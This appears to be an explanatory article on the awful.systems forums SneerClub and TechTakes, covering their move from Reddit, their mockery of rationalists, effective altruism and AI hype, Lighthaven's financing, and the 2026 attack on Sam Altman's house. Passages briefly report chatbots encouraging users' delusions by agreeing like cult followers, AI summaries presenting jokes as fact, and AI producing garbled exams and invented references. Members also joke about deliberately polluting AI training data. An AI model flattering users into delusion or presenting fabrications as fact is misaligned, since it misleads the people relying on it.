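# Awful.systems: the forum site of SneerClub and TechTakes

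## What is awful.systems, and how did a Reddit forum end up there?

Awful.systems is a small discussion website where people post links to things they find foolish, mostly in and around the technology industry, and make fun of them. Members of the Reddit forum r/SneerClub set it up in 2023, and volunteers run it. Its two best-known forums are SneerClub, which mocks a cluster of intellectual movements with roots in the San Francisco Bay Area, and TechTakes, which mocks the technology industry and the hype around AI. Members call a mocking post or comment a sneer. As on Reddit, anyone with an account can post links or text, other people can comment, and votes move posts up or down.

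Most of the jokes are written for readers who already know the targets, often from years of following them. One newcomer, who found the old Reddit forum by searching for "effective altruism", wrote that after ten minutes of browsing they were completely confused about what effective altruism was and more confused about the forum.

### The people it mocks

The rationalists are a community that grew up around LessWrong, a forum that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and around blogs such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. They try to notice and correct cognitive biases, the systematic errors in how people think. The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* distinguishes the aim of forming true beliefs about the world from that of acting in a way that achieves one's goals. Common interests include probability and the danger that a future AI might destroy humanity.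 The group's edges are blurry, and people who have drifted away from it call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist". SneerClub's members call Yudkowsky "Yud" and sometimes call Alexander "Scoot". Their standing joke is that people who named themselves after good reasoning reason badly and present their prejudices as science.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most measurable good with money and careers. It began with global poverty, but according to Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022), a growing number of its members have since turned to ensuring that humanity, or its "posthuman descendants", survives for millions or even trillions of years. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* traces the name "longtermism" to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and lists badly aligned AI and engineered pathogens as the threats that longtermists think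 most probable. Both articles are attacks, but effective altruists would recognise the change of priorities they describe. Sneers about EA tend to mock the contrast between buying a mosquito net and planning for the far future. Another regular subject is Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

"AI doom" is the site's usual name for the view that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who hold the view more often speak of existential risk or AI safety. Yudkowsky, one of its longest-standing advocates, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute once hoped to design a safe superhuman AI and now campaigns against anybody building one. In December 2025 a SneerClub regular called CinnasVerses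 joked that MIRI had failed to figure out how to build Friend Computer and had then switched to arguing that Friend Computer might not be our friend. Friend Computer is the cheerful, murderous machine that rules the city in the tabletop game *Paranoia*.

SneerClub calls all of these people "TREACLES." Its sidebar, the box of text beside the posts, gives the forum's purpose as "Hurling ordure at the TREACLES, especially those closely related to LessWrong." The word is an anagram of TESCREAL, an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres explains in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres wanted a shorter way to refer to transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. TREACLES presumably stands for the same seven movements, with the letters rearranged to spell the plural of "treacle," a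 syrup.

*The TESCREAL bungle*, by a critic of the term, has plain definitions of the less familiar parts:

- Transhumanists want technologies that would give people much longer lives and new mental or physical abilities.
- Extropians want to settle space and create, or become, many kinds of posthuman mind.
- Singularitarians expect humans to build a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
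- Cosmism is a near-synonym of extropianism.

If two of the seven names mean nearly the same thing, the list makes the cluster look slightly bigger than it is. Torres uses the acronym seriously, to claim that the seven belong together. That claim matters much less for SneerClub, because its sidebar immediately narrows the target to people close to LessWrong.

### From r/badphilosophy to r/SneerClub

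Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators and rules. One of them, r/badphilosophy, exists to make fun of bad philosophy from around the internet. In the mid-2010s, people posted there about Yudkowsky and LessWrong so often that the topic got its own forum. Newcomers asked about the forum's origin in two old threads and got similar answers. One member said r/badphilosophy had been getting too many posts about this group. Another remembered the posts as scattered over several forums for bad scholarship and not always a good fit for any of them, so a single place for everything made sense.

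LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* also describes the founders as apparent contributors to r/badphilosophy. The entry says r/SneerClub has been a forum for critics of the rationalists "since 2016", but it also quotes r/badphilosophy's sidebar, which advertises SneerClub as "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". Either year could be right, because the sidebar line is a joke and may refer to when the mockery began rather than when the forum opened.

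The name came from Yudkowsky. In a comment that the wiki entry quotes, he described "Sneer Clubs" as groups of people who enjoy getting together to pick on designated targets, and gave the sceptics' site RationalWiki as a probable example. The founders of r/SneerClub took the insult as their name and put his comment in the sidebar.

Many of the people who joined had once liked what they now mocked. One had found LessWrong as a psychology student and enjoyed its material on biases and decision theory, then soured on it after deciding that Yudkowsky was watering down textbook ideas and giving them new names. Another still shared the rationalists' stated goals and wanted to work out where the project had gone wrong. The jokes were dense partly because former insiders were writing them for other former insiders.

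### The 2023 move

For most of its history, Reddit let outside programmers use its API, the interface through which other programs can read and write its data, for free. People used it to build phone apps, moderation tools and research archives. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for the API according to use. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, explained that companies such as Google and OpenAI were training language models on Reddit's posts, and that he saw no need to give them all that value for free.

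The new prices also applied to developers of independent Reddit apps. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* reports that Christian Selig, who made Apollo, the most popular of these apps for the iPhone, had about 50,000 paying subscribers and calculated that the new prices would cost him $20 million a year. Apollo and several other apps announced that they would close at the end of June. Platformer doubted that AI was the whole explanation. Independent apps did not show Reddit's advertisements, and Reddit was preparing to sell shares to the public. Huffman told users that the company would "continue to be profit-driven until profits arrive".

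On 12 June moderators closed about 7,000 subreddits in protest, which briefly crashed Reddit. Most planned to reopen within 48 hours, while others meant to stay closed until Reddit gave in. Although moderators had run these forums for years, Reddit owned them and could take them over. In July it took control of a large one that had not reopened, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes Over One of the Biggest Protesting Subreddits*.

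Lemmy, a free program for running a Reddit-like site of forums, links, comments and votes, already existed when Reddit announced its plans in April. Within days, one of Lemmy's maintainers was welcoming people who had come to look at it because of those plans. Members of r/SneerClub used it to start awful.systems. The site shows each forum's age in whole years beside its description. SneerClub was listed as two years old in both the summer of 2025 and April 2026, so it must have opened between about April and August of 2023. Those were the months of the dispute, which is good evidence that the dispute prompted the move, but the timing alone doesn't establish how much the founders cared about API prices and how much they just wanted to be off Reddit.

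Awful.systems hosts an archive of old r/SneerClub threads, including the two about the forum's origins, so that the discussions remain readable whatever Reddit does with the originals.

The Reddit forum came back about a year later, and AI played a part in that too. Reddit had sold Google access to its posts, and in May 2024 Google's new AI search summaries began presenting old Reddit jokes as fact. The best-known case is in the title of 404 Media's *Google is paying Reddit 60 million for fucksmith to tell its users to eat glue*; fucksmith was the Reddit user who had made the joke. 404 Media noted that people had predicted this when the deal was announced, and had half hoped that Reddit's nonsense would poison Google's AI. A mid-2024 post on SneerClub credited those headlines with inspiring "the return", and proposed that if Reddit was going to sell its data to Google, members might as well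 flood it with sludge. The proposal was a joke, but no other reason for the return is on record.

Since then the two forums have run side by side. The awful.systems sidebar did not mention Reddit in the autumn of 2024, but by the summer of 2025 it included the line "See our twin at Reddit", which was still there in April 2026. Members sometimes copy posts from one forum to the other. Early in 2026 a member called lurker copied over a thread about Yudkowsky so that people on the newer site would not miss it. Another post was moved there because Reddit objected to its link to the newsletter of Curtis Yarvin, a writer who argues against democracy.

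### Servers, admins and Philthy

Unlike Reddit, Lemmy is made up of hundreds of independently run servers, called instances, each with its own admins and rules. Instances exchange posts through a process called federation, which is most comparable to email. Someone with an account on one instance can subscribe to a forum on another. Their server then receives copies of new posts, and any comments they make on those copies are sent back to the original. The servers use a common protocol, ActivityPub, which also connects them to Mastodon, a Twitter-like network of sites.

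The arrangement suits people who have just fallen out with a company. Lemmy's *About The Project* promises "no advertising, monetizing, or venture capital, ever", and an instance's admins can ban users from the whole site without asking anyone. But the network is small. Three public counts made at about the same time ranged from 376 to 512 instances and from roughly 36,000 to 50,000 monthly active users. It also depends on volunteers, who can quit. One of the largest instances, lemm.ee, held copies of many awful.systems posts. It closed in 2025 because most of its admins had stepped down, mainly from burnout, according to *Fediverse Report*.

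The admin who runs the awful.systems servers goes by self, in lower case, and has tried to plan for that kind of ending. The servers use NixOS, a version of Linux in which the administrator defines a machine's whole setup in configuration files, so the same files will reproduce that setup on another computer. Self has published the site's files, explaining that they can be used to rebuild it elsewhere "if I get hit by a bus". The posts and accounts are stored separately in a database, so the plan also requires a surviving admin with a recent backup.

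Self has also insisted on keeping the site small. After it opened, Meta's social network Threads began to federate with independent servers. In *now that threads is starting to federate, they sure as fuck aren’t with us*, self refused the connection and offered a recipe for a cocktail to drink while meditating on what AOL and then Google had done to Usenet, the network of discussion groups that came before the web. Self explained in the comments that running a huge instance with no particular focus looked miserable, judging by the admins who did it, and that a narrow one could keep its tone and remain "utterly inhospitable for bigots of all types".

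David Gerard, who writes about cryptocurrency and AI, is another admin and the site's most visible contributor. He posts regularly to SneerClub, and many of the links on TechTakes come from his news site, Pivot to AI. He also moderates Buttcoin, the site's forum for mocking cryptocurrency.

The site no longer runs on standard Lemmy but on Philthy, a fork (a separately developed copy of the code) that its admins maintain. In their published explanation, the admins thank Lemmy's developers for "considerable efforts" but complain that the developers do not want to hear from people who run Lemmy sites and often do not understand the problems those people report. They quote a developer with the handle nutomic: "if you leave Lemmy it means less work and less complaints for us." The admins replied that they were taking him up on the offer.

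Other instances had similar complaints. Beehaw's admins talked of moving to different software, and people from several large instances began writing a replacement for Lemmy called Sublinks. In fairness to nutomic, a very small team was maintaining Lemmy when the Reddit users arrived, and a developer in that position might well be relieved when a dissatisfied user leaves.

The wish list for Philthy shows some of what running a federated site involves. One item would remove copies from Mastodon when someone deletes the original on awful.systems. Another, "The Firehose", would show admins everything that leaves their server. The code stays under Lemmy's open licence, so Lemmy's developers can adopt any improvement.

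### What each forum is for

SneerClub is for the TREACLES. Posts about making money in the AI industry are welcome there if they are closely enough related to AI doom, and otherwise belong on TechTakes. The sidebar also warns that the forum is not a debate club, and that moderators ban "race scientists", people who argue that some races are innately less intelligent than others.

TechTakes has a broader scope. According to its sidebar, it is a place for anyone who has seen a clueless opinion from a "big brain tech dude" to vent, and suitable material includes venture capitalists and the "orange site". The orange site is Hacker News, a discussion board popular with programmers and start-up founders. Complaints too short for their own post go into a recurring open thread called the Stubsack.

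The other forums exist partly because people who mock technology often like it a great deal. *NotAwfulTech* is for "cool tech news you don't want to sneer at", though the technology doesn't have to be non-awful, "or else we wouldn't have any posts". Members have shared a video about a man who wrote software that his quadriplegic brother can control with two buttons, and the news that the United Nations had adopted one programmer's home-made defence against bots that scrape websites. Someone else posted their own reference site on the busy beaver problem, a puzzle about how long a very short computer program can run before it stops.

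*FreeAssembly* is for making things. Its founding post describes it as the site's answer to Hacker News, a place where programmers, designers and artists can collaborate without "toxic personalities or corporate interests" in charge. The idea had been around for some time when, in 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool present on most Linux systems. Whoever planted it had first spent a long time winning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer, and the founding post cites this as proof of how badly open-source communities can treat people. Projects must be non-commercial and carry licences that let others reuse the work.

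Much of FreeAssembly's early discussion was about a quarrel inside the NixOS project over its treatment of marginalised contributors and its ties to military contractors. Awful.systems runs on NixOS, so the outcome mattered to the site, and members soon discussed forking NixOS as well.

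## What does SneerClub say about rationalists, effective altruists and AI doom?

A typical SneerClub post is a link, a quotation and a joke, written for readers who already agree. Members' reasons for their criticism are easier to find in the archived Reddit threads, where some gave long, patient answers to newcomers who asked why members were so annoyed. In newer posts, members mostly apply the same few arguments to new material, and occasionally add research.

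### Good reasoning from bad premises

The clearest version of the criticism comes from the member who still shared the rationalists' stated aims. This person saw value in cataloguing cognitive biases and liked thinking in degrees of confidence instead of true and false, but objected to how Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, went about it. Many of its posts, the member wrote, take the form "obviously X is true, therefore", followed by a thousand-word essay with a reactionary conclusion. The member considered the essays usually logical and reasonably well sourced, but said that X may be false, or true but missing context that changes the conclusion, or too complicated to call true or false. The member, a progressive, had noticed the problem when X was "some races are smarter than others", and imagined that the forum's Marxists had first noticed it when X was "capitalism is awesome".

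This is a good criticism. Arguing well from a bad premise doesn't fix the premise, and may just produce a longer and more convincing essay. But the criticism applies to almost anyone, including the critics, who by this account were on the left and noticed the premises that people on the left would be likely to notice.

The former psychology student also complained more broadly that LessWrong replaces history and social science with armchair theory and popular evolutionary psychology, and is even worse at philosophy. As evidence, members pointed to a debate between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci about copying a mind into a computer. Pigliucci said that shutting down the original body would be murder. Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't be if doctors anaesthetised the body, copied the brain and never woke the original, because there would then be only one continuation of the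 person. The member who posted the exchange called this "Olympic level gymnastics". But Yudkowsky and Pigliucci mostly just have different theories of personal identity, and Yudkowsky's answer isn't silly. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades, and some of them also hold that a person survives wherever their memories and character continue.

The same former student saw rationalism as Christianity filtered through the Enlightenment, with history heading for a technological paradise. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong post, rejects the comparison, arguing that if AI is going to set off an "intelligence explosion", the right concepts for describing it won't look much like old religious hopes and fears, even if people could use the result to fulfil some of those hopes. That limited point seems right. A resemblance to religion might help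 explain why people like an idea, but it is poor evidence that the idea is false.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, has offered a more general defence. In its late-2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it proposes checking whether the things LessWrong noticed before everyone else turned out to matter. It lists AI, deep learning, cryptocurrency, the COVID pandemic, prediction markets and the replication crisis (the discovery that many published scientific results don't hold up when other researchers repeat the work). A community reasoning from bad premises should do badly on this test, but Lightcone chose the examples in hindsight, while asking for money, and included only successes.

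Few sneers are much harsher than one admission in the appeal itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote that the harm done by the rationalists' wider social circle is probably "of comparable magnitude to the positive effects, with unclear overall sign".

### Made-up numbers

In the thread that began with a search for "effective altruism", a member described think tanks that work on existential risk as "charlatan land". Another visitor, who was considering a career in AI or animal welfare research, asked why.

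The member who answered questioned several steps in the usual argument for AI doom, beginning with the idea of superhuman intelligence. The member said that nobody knows how intelligence works. Drawing on the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, the member suggested that human intelligence may be a bundle of trade-offs, so there may be no single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Even a cleverer machine might lose to human numbers and logistics. It might also be unable to improve itself, have complicated aims that don't involve destroying the world, or lack the workers and materials to destroy it.

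The member then turned to probabilities, writing that rationalists are "plugging in values that *feel* right" and have no way to derive them from observation. This matters because many of them choose causes by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. If a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has a one in a hundred chance of happening, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, more than enough to justify a great deal of spending. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight. When no measurement can show which probability is right, whoever picks it largely decides whether the spending is justified.

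People still give such figures. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting a 25 percent chance on things going "really, really badly". The public can learn from the number how worried a well-informed person is, but nobody can check it the way an insurer checks the rate of house fires.

The member concluded that money and careers should go to known dangers such as mass extinction and nuclear weapons, and that people should leave the extreme hypotheticals to science fiction writers.

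Someone more sympathetic to the rationalists replied that this missed the point. The commenter argued that most rationalists were also unsure, but leaned towards expecting a catastrophe because AI was progressing so fast. Nobody knew whether intelligence is a set of trade-offs or what an AI's motives would be, they said, because hardly anyone was studying these questions, and that was a reason to pay experts to find out. According to Lightcone's appeal, a newcomer relying on public writing in 2017 would have needed more than 200 hours to understand the field, if they could at all.

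The critic also conceded that rationalists "have as little (or even less) evidence for their assertions as I do". If that is true, the critic can't conclude that the danger is negligible. Only near certainty that it won't happen would justify spending nothing. With so little evidence, rationalists can't give a confident probability either, or show that AI deserves money more than malaria does. That leaves a case for spending something on finding out, which is roughly what the visitor concluded. They still thought the risk deserved some research, but had decided that it was overblown and were wondering about data science for global health.

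AI has become far more capable since that exchange, which weakens the critic's suggestion that engineers would find nothing to turn up. This progress is much weaker evidence against the critic's doubt that a very capable system would try to kill people.

Critics outside SneerClub have also asked for better evidence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fullest popular statement of the case for AI doom. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that a book with that title should be filled with evidence, and challenged the evidence it gave. They have an interest in the matter, since they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

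### Doom as advertising

Another objection is that even sincere warnings can be "criti-hype", which is criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated claims and so helps to spread them. If a company boasts that its chatbot will soon outthink everybody, and a critic replies that it will therefore kill everybody, the critic has accepted the company's claim. Readers come away believing that the product is extremely powerful, and nobody has asked whether it works or what harm it is doing now.

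In early 2026 a member called swlabr applied the idea to *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that approaches AI through a director's thoughts about his child. Judging only from the trailer, swlabr wrote that the film looked like "critihype the movie", and expected to hear more about it over the next month.

In April another member, istewart, made a similar complaint about the *New Yorker*'s long, critical profile of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In istewart's view, the magazine could raise doubts about Altman's character but not about his technology at the same time. A reader could finish such an article distrusting Altman but still believing that he controls a miraculous machine.

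Altman had helped to create that impression. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), Altman raised billions of dollars largely through his rhetoric. When he called for calmer language that April, after the attack on his house, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had made the language so heated in the first place.

Many people who warn about AI want to slow it down or stop it, which is a reason to doubt that their warnings are advertising. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Holly Elmore of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI, was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened.

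Still, the objection is about the effect of warnings, and even a sincere campaigner could unintentionally promote AI companies. Some of the better evidence for this comes from Lightcone, whose appeals present it as an achievement that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. A sneerer could read that as an admission, because a forum full of warnings about superhuman AI may have helped persuade people that they could build it. The warnings may also have made the same people more careful, and nobody can know what would have happened without LessWrong. The charge of criti-hype is more convincing against executives who warn about their own products than against campaigners who want a law to stop them.

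### Race science

SneerClub also accuses the movement of tolerating race science and far-right politics. A post from about August 2024 cites an article by Ali Breland in *The Atlantic* about anonymous accounts that promote supposed links between race and intelligence. Some had more than 100,000 followers. Elon Musk often replied to one of them, and the investors Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Paul Graham followed at least one of two such accounts. Breland cautioned that following an account does not by itself show what someone believes, but saw it as a sign of the accounts' reach.

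The passage in the post is about technology executives and does not mention LessWrong or effective altruism. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of effective altruism's largest donors, offers members more relevant support. According to one member's summary of an essay Moskovitz published in February 2024, he objected to people using "cognitive decoupling" as an excuse to explore eugenics.

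The usual rationalist defence is decoupling, which means judging a claim separately from its associations and from the people who believe it. Rationalists argue that anyone who wants true beliefs has to be able to examine ugly claims, and that examining a claim is different from endorsing it. The principle is hard to fault, but people who decouple should then judge the claim on the evidence, and being taboo isn't evidence that a claim is true. SneerClub offers little help with weighing the evidence. Members sometimes link to a rebuttal, such as the 2024 essay *No, intelligence is not like height*, but moderators delete race scientists' posts instead of letting members argue with them.

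Moskovitz's foundation later stopped funding the kind of work Lightcone Infrastructure does. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone says it lost several past funders because of "political or institutional constraints" and that those funders still think it is good value. Members found a deleted post in which Moskovitz said his concerns about the movement were moral, not just reputational. One member took the lost funding as proof that sneering works. Nothing they cited shows that Moskovitz reads SneerClub, or how much race science influenced his decision.

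### Who owns Lighthaven?

Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former hotel in Berkeley. In December 2025 CinnasVerses read the 2024 tax filings of several rationalist and effective altruist charities and noticed that Lightcone's listed no land or buildings. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate charity known for its workshops on reasoning, reported $22,026,042 in land, buildings and equipment, and $20,848,988 in mortgages and other secured debts. This suggested that CFAR owned the campus, yet Habryka was telling donors that if Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven.

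There is a mundane explanation, most of which CinnasVerses gave in a later post. LessWrong and Lighthaven operated inside CFAR as independent projects until the end of 2024, so CFAR's accounts for that year would naturally include the campus. CinnasVerses nevertheless opened a second post in April 2026 by saying that rationalist organisations "were telling their members one thing and the taxman another", which the filings don't establish.

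The April post was about who had lent the money. FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued CFAR to recover funds that came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, and the court papers describe the purchase. A company called Lightcone RG bought the hotel around 4 November 2022 with a $20 million loan from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company, to cover the purchase and renovation. Slimrock received a deed of trust, which, much like a mortgage, lets the lender take the property if the borrower stops paying. CinnasVerses quoted *The Guardian*, which named Slimrock's owner as Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune with Skype and gives heavily to work on AI risk.

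CinnasVerses then offered a "hypothesis" that Lighthaven was security for Tallinn's loan. This was the best-supported part of the post, because it was already in the court papers. Lightcone also mentions "the mortgage from Jaan Tallinn" in a public comment on its 2024 appeal.

The post then infers that people who donate to Lightcone end up paying Slimrock, which is partly right. By Lightcone's own figures, Lighthaven fell about $400,000 short in 2025 after a $1 million payment on the loan, and another $1 million went to a payment deferred from 2024. Donations covered both, so about $1.4 million of the $3.1 million donated that year went towards the campus and its loan. CinnasVerses also speculated about Tallinn's taxes without citing any record of them.

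Habryka had described the arrangement differently. Asked whether the FTX lawsuit put the campus in danger, he said that "100% of the equity in Lighthaven is owned by a Jaan Tallinn owned company", and that the details were "a bit messy". Taken literally, this doesn't match the court papers, because a lender holds a debt, and equity is what remains for the owner after debts are paid. Habryka may have been speaking loosely. In its comment, Lightcone valued the campus at about $20 million, the size of the loan, and guessed that most buyers would pay about $15 million. On those figures, a sale would at best repay Tallinn and leave nothing for anyone else.

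By June 2026 the argument had moved on to whether Lightcone's yearly payments of $1 million were interest or repayments. Lightcone describes them as interest at 5 percent. CinnasVerses, whose April post had originally said that a loan "usually comes with interest", now insisted that they were instalments on an interest-free loan. The amount fits both descriptions, because $1 million is one-twentieth of the $20 million loan. After twenty years, Lightcone would still owe Tallinn $20 million if the payments were interest, but nothing if they were instalments. CinnasVerses cited no loan agreement, so Lightcone's description is the better evidence.

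### The April 2026 attack

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Soyweiser, a SneerClub member, soon started a thread about it. "Extremely likely the guy was a lesswronger", Soyweiser wrote, or at least someone radicalised by that sort of thinking. Soyweiser acknowledged that not much else seemed to be known.

That was true. The Decoder initially reported that there was no information about who had done it or why. Altman suspected a connection with the *New Yorker* profile.

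Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* recounts the federal complaint's allegation that he told security staff he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Reporters soon found essays in which he warned that AI would exterminate humanity. Longview Investigations had interviewed him in January, after finding him on the chat server of the protest group Stop AI. He said the arguments of Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, all prominent voices on AI risk, were what "really got me into it."

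The broader half of Soyweiser's guess held up well, but the narrower half did not. The reporting traces Moreno-Gama's path through YouTube videos and Discord servers, and none of it shows that he belonged to LessWrong. He had joined PauseAI's server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and a moderator warned him about one of them. Dee, in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*, doubted that anyone would find a murderer at Lighthaven but could imagine one reading LessWrong without an account. Nobody can rule that out, but such a reader would be a "lesswronger" only under a broad definition.

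GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism online, notes that he was also reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. The manifesto that police say he carried cites predictions about AI by Amodei, the head of an AI company, according to RealClearMarkets. His lawyer has told the court that he was having a mental health crisis. Yudkowsky and PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the rationalist writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

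Soyweiser had access to none of this, and could have said "plausibly" and been right. Instead, Soyweiser said "extremely likely" because it felt right, which is how the member in the old thread had accused rationalists of choosing probabilities.

In a later edit to the post, Soyweiser wondered whether gunfire that struck Altman's home a few days after the first attack was a "follow up false flag", since the bottle hadn't broken the first time. Soyweiser gave no other reason for the suspicion, and Newsday (2026) reports that the bomb in the first attack set an outside gate alight.

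Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

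## What does TechTakes say about AI hype, and how have its claims held up?

People on TechTakes complain about products that are already on sale, so their claims are easier to test than those on SneerClub, where members mostly argue about what AI might do one day.

They also complain about the industry's opinions. After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's house, so many Hacker News users excused the violence that the site's moderator, Dan Gackle, said the thread made him want to find something else to do with his life. The awful.systems regular corbin remarked that Gackle had not seemed ashamed of the antisemitic comments on Hacker News.

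Members also often mock venture capitalists. In mid-2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a manifesto that sorted politicians into those who support "Little Tech", those who oppose it, and those in the middle, with whom the firm works "in good faith". A member parodied this as the rules of a burger counter, where people who want hamburger get it, people who abstain do not, and anyone with questions goes to the shift supervisor in good faith.

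### The Stubsack

The Stubsack, the open thread for short sneers, started as an experiment ("Let's see if this goes anywhere") and became weekly. Early introductions included an invitation to "let loose a primal scream without collecting footnotes first", and newer ones still include the line "go forth and be mid" (mediocre). Anyone whose sneer turns out well can copy it into its own post. Arguing is discouraged, and one notice reads "We are here to sneer, not to bicker".

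Some of the jokes are elaborate. One winter a member called blakestacey began posting about imaginary "non-Riemannian hypersquares", hoping to give AI companies "the world's most bizarre training set". Blakestacey then reviewed a made-up textbook on the subject.

In the *Stubsack* (2026) for the week ending 1 February, 47 people wrote 209 posts. Some of them discussed an essay on P versus NP by Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It belongs to complexity theory, and a member who studies that field, lagrangeinterpolator, explained what was wrong with the essay.

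Wolfram hoped to make progress by examining Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer, to see what they do. Lagrangeinterpolator compared this to announcing ideas about the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved puzzle about whole numbers, after trying the numbers from 1 to 30. Turing machines are harder to study this way than numbers, because some never stop and no general method can tell which. P and NP also classify problems, such as packing boxes into a bin, but Wolfram was studying arbitrary machines that might not solve any problem anyone cares about.

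This is a better explanation than many readers would get from a newspaper. But lagrangeinterpolator also wrote that none of Wolfram's examples considered a machine's input, which nobody could know without reading the whole essay, and lagrangeinterpolator had already admitted to not reading most of it in detail. Another member, v0ldek, simply agreed and added that students in introductory courses make the same mistake as Wolfram.

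Elsewhere in the thread, mirrorwitch proposed, "without argument", that every regular user of a chatbot is undergoing "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that chatbots encourage. In this theory, the user is like a cult leader and the chatbot is like a follower who keeps agreeing. o7___o7 responded with a BBC journalist's account of feeling nervous about breaking up with an AI companion. The cult comparison is an interesting guess about how a chatbot could make someone's odd ideas odder, but one journalist's nervousness is not much evidence about every regular user.

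### Pivot to AI

David Gerard started *Pivot to AI* in June 2024. He promises "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble, every weekday", and in September 2025 he was posting at weekends too. The site's slogan, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", mocks what enthusiasts tell people who complain. Gerard publishes the stories as short articles and as recordings that mostly last three to eight minutes, usually with a list of sources. He asks his audience for donations and occasionally runs a guest article, such as one by Nicholas Weaver on giant data centres.

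The plan was based on Molly White's *Web3 is Going Just Great*, a running log of thefts, frauds and collapses in cryptocurrency. Gerard described it as "web3 is going great but it's AI", and said White approved because it stopped people nagging her to start one.

Gerard thinks many of the people who promoted cryptocurrency have moved on to AI. In 1/200's podcast interview *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, from about September 2026, he said that AI is mainly a financial story, that the big companies' language models are not a viable industry, and that the bubble must burst at some point.

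A log of failures can show that something keeps going wrong, but not how often, because reports whose references are all real rarely make the news. Similarly, Lightcone's list of things LessWrong noticed early can't show how often LessWrong notices things early, because the list leaves out what the site missed.

### What members complain about

The main complaint on TechTakes is that AI products don't work. In June 2026 a member called YourNetworkIsHaunted described a final exam for trainee electricians that an instructor had been encouraged to write with AI. The instructor gave it 100 questions and got back 36. "1-2 inches" became "12", and a question about a 30 mm conduit became one about a 30-inch conduit, although the tables in the electrical code stop at 6 inches. Most of the errors were small, but students taking a timed test had to keep wondering whether they had missed something or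 the question was nonsense. The example shows how a few errors can make people distrust everything else on the page, but it is only one exam, and YourNetworkIsHaunted didn't name the AI system.

Invented references are a special case of this, and they are particularly easy to check, since a cited work either exists or it doesn't.

Members also object to AI companies' use of other people's writing, music and pictures. In 2024 they were angry that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to its authors' research for almost £8 million. The authors said the publisher had not told them or let them opt out. When Anthropic settled with authors in September 2025, Gerard wrote in his headline that it had paid them off with "just $1.5 billion". Not all courts have agreed with the critics. In consecutive articles that November, with equally plain headlines, Gerard reported that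 Getty Images had lost a British case over the image generator Stable Diffusion and that GEMA, a German music rights society, had won one against OpenAI over song lyrics.

Members have complained about AI's energy use, citing Google's removal of its pledge to reach net zero carbon emissions and the use of old jet turbines to power data centres. One member recommended an interview with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, about using generative AI for jobs that older methods do with much less energy. The member's post exaggerates in saying that looking up an answer uses "infinitely" less energy than generating one, since a search also uses electricity, but it is fair to ask whether a search would have been enough.

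The remaining complaints are that AI saves less work than its makers say and can't do the impressive things they describe. Gerard even doubts some of the job losses that companies attribute to AI. His March 2026 article about the payments company Block was headlined "Block's AI layoffs are fake too".

### Which claims held up?

Gerard dates his articles, so it is possible to go back and compare his headlines with what happened next.

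On 13 September 2025 he posted "Canadian education report riddled with fake AI references". On 7 October, according to mypodcastdata's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI*, he reported that Deloitte Australia had retracted a report written with ChatGPT and refunded the government.

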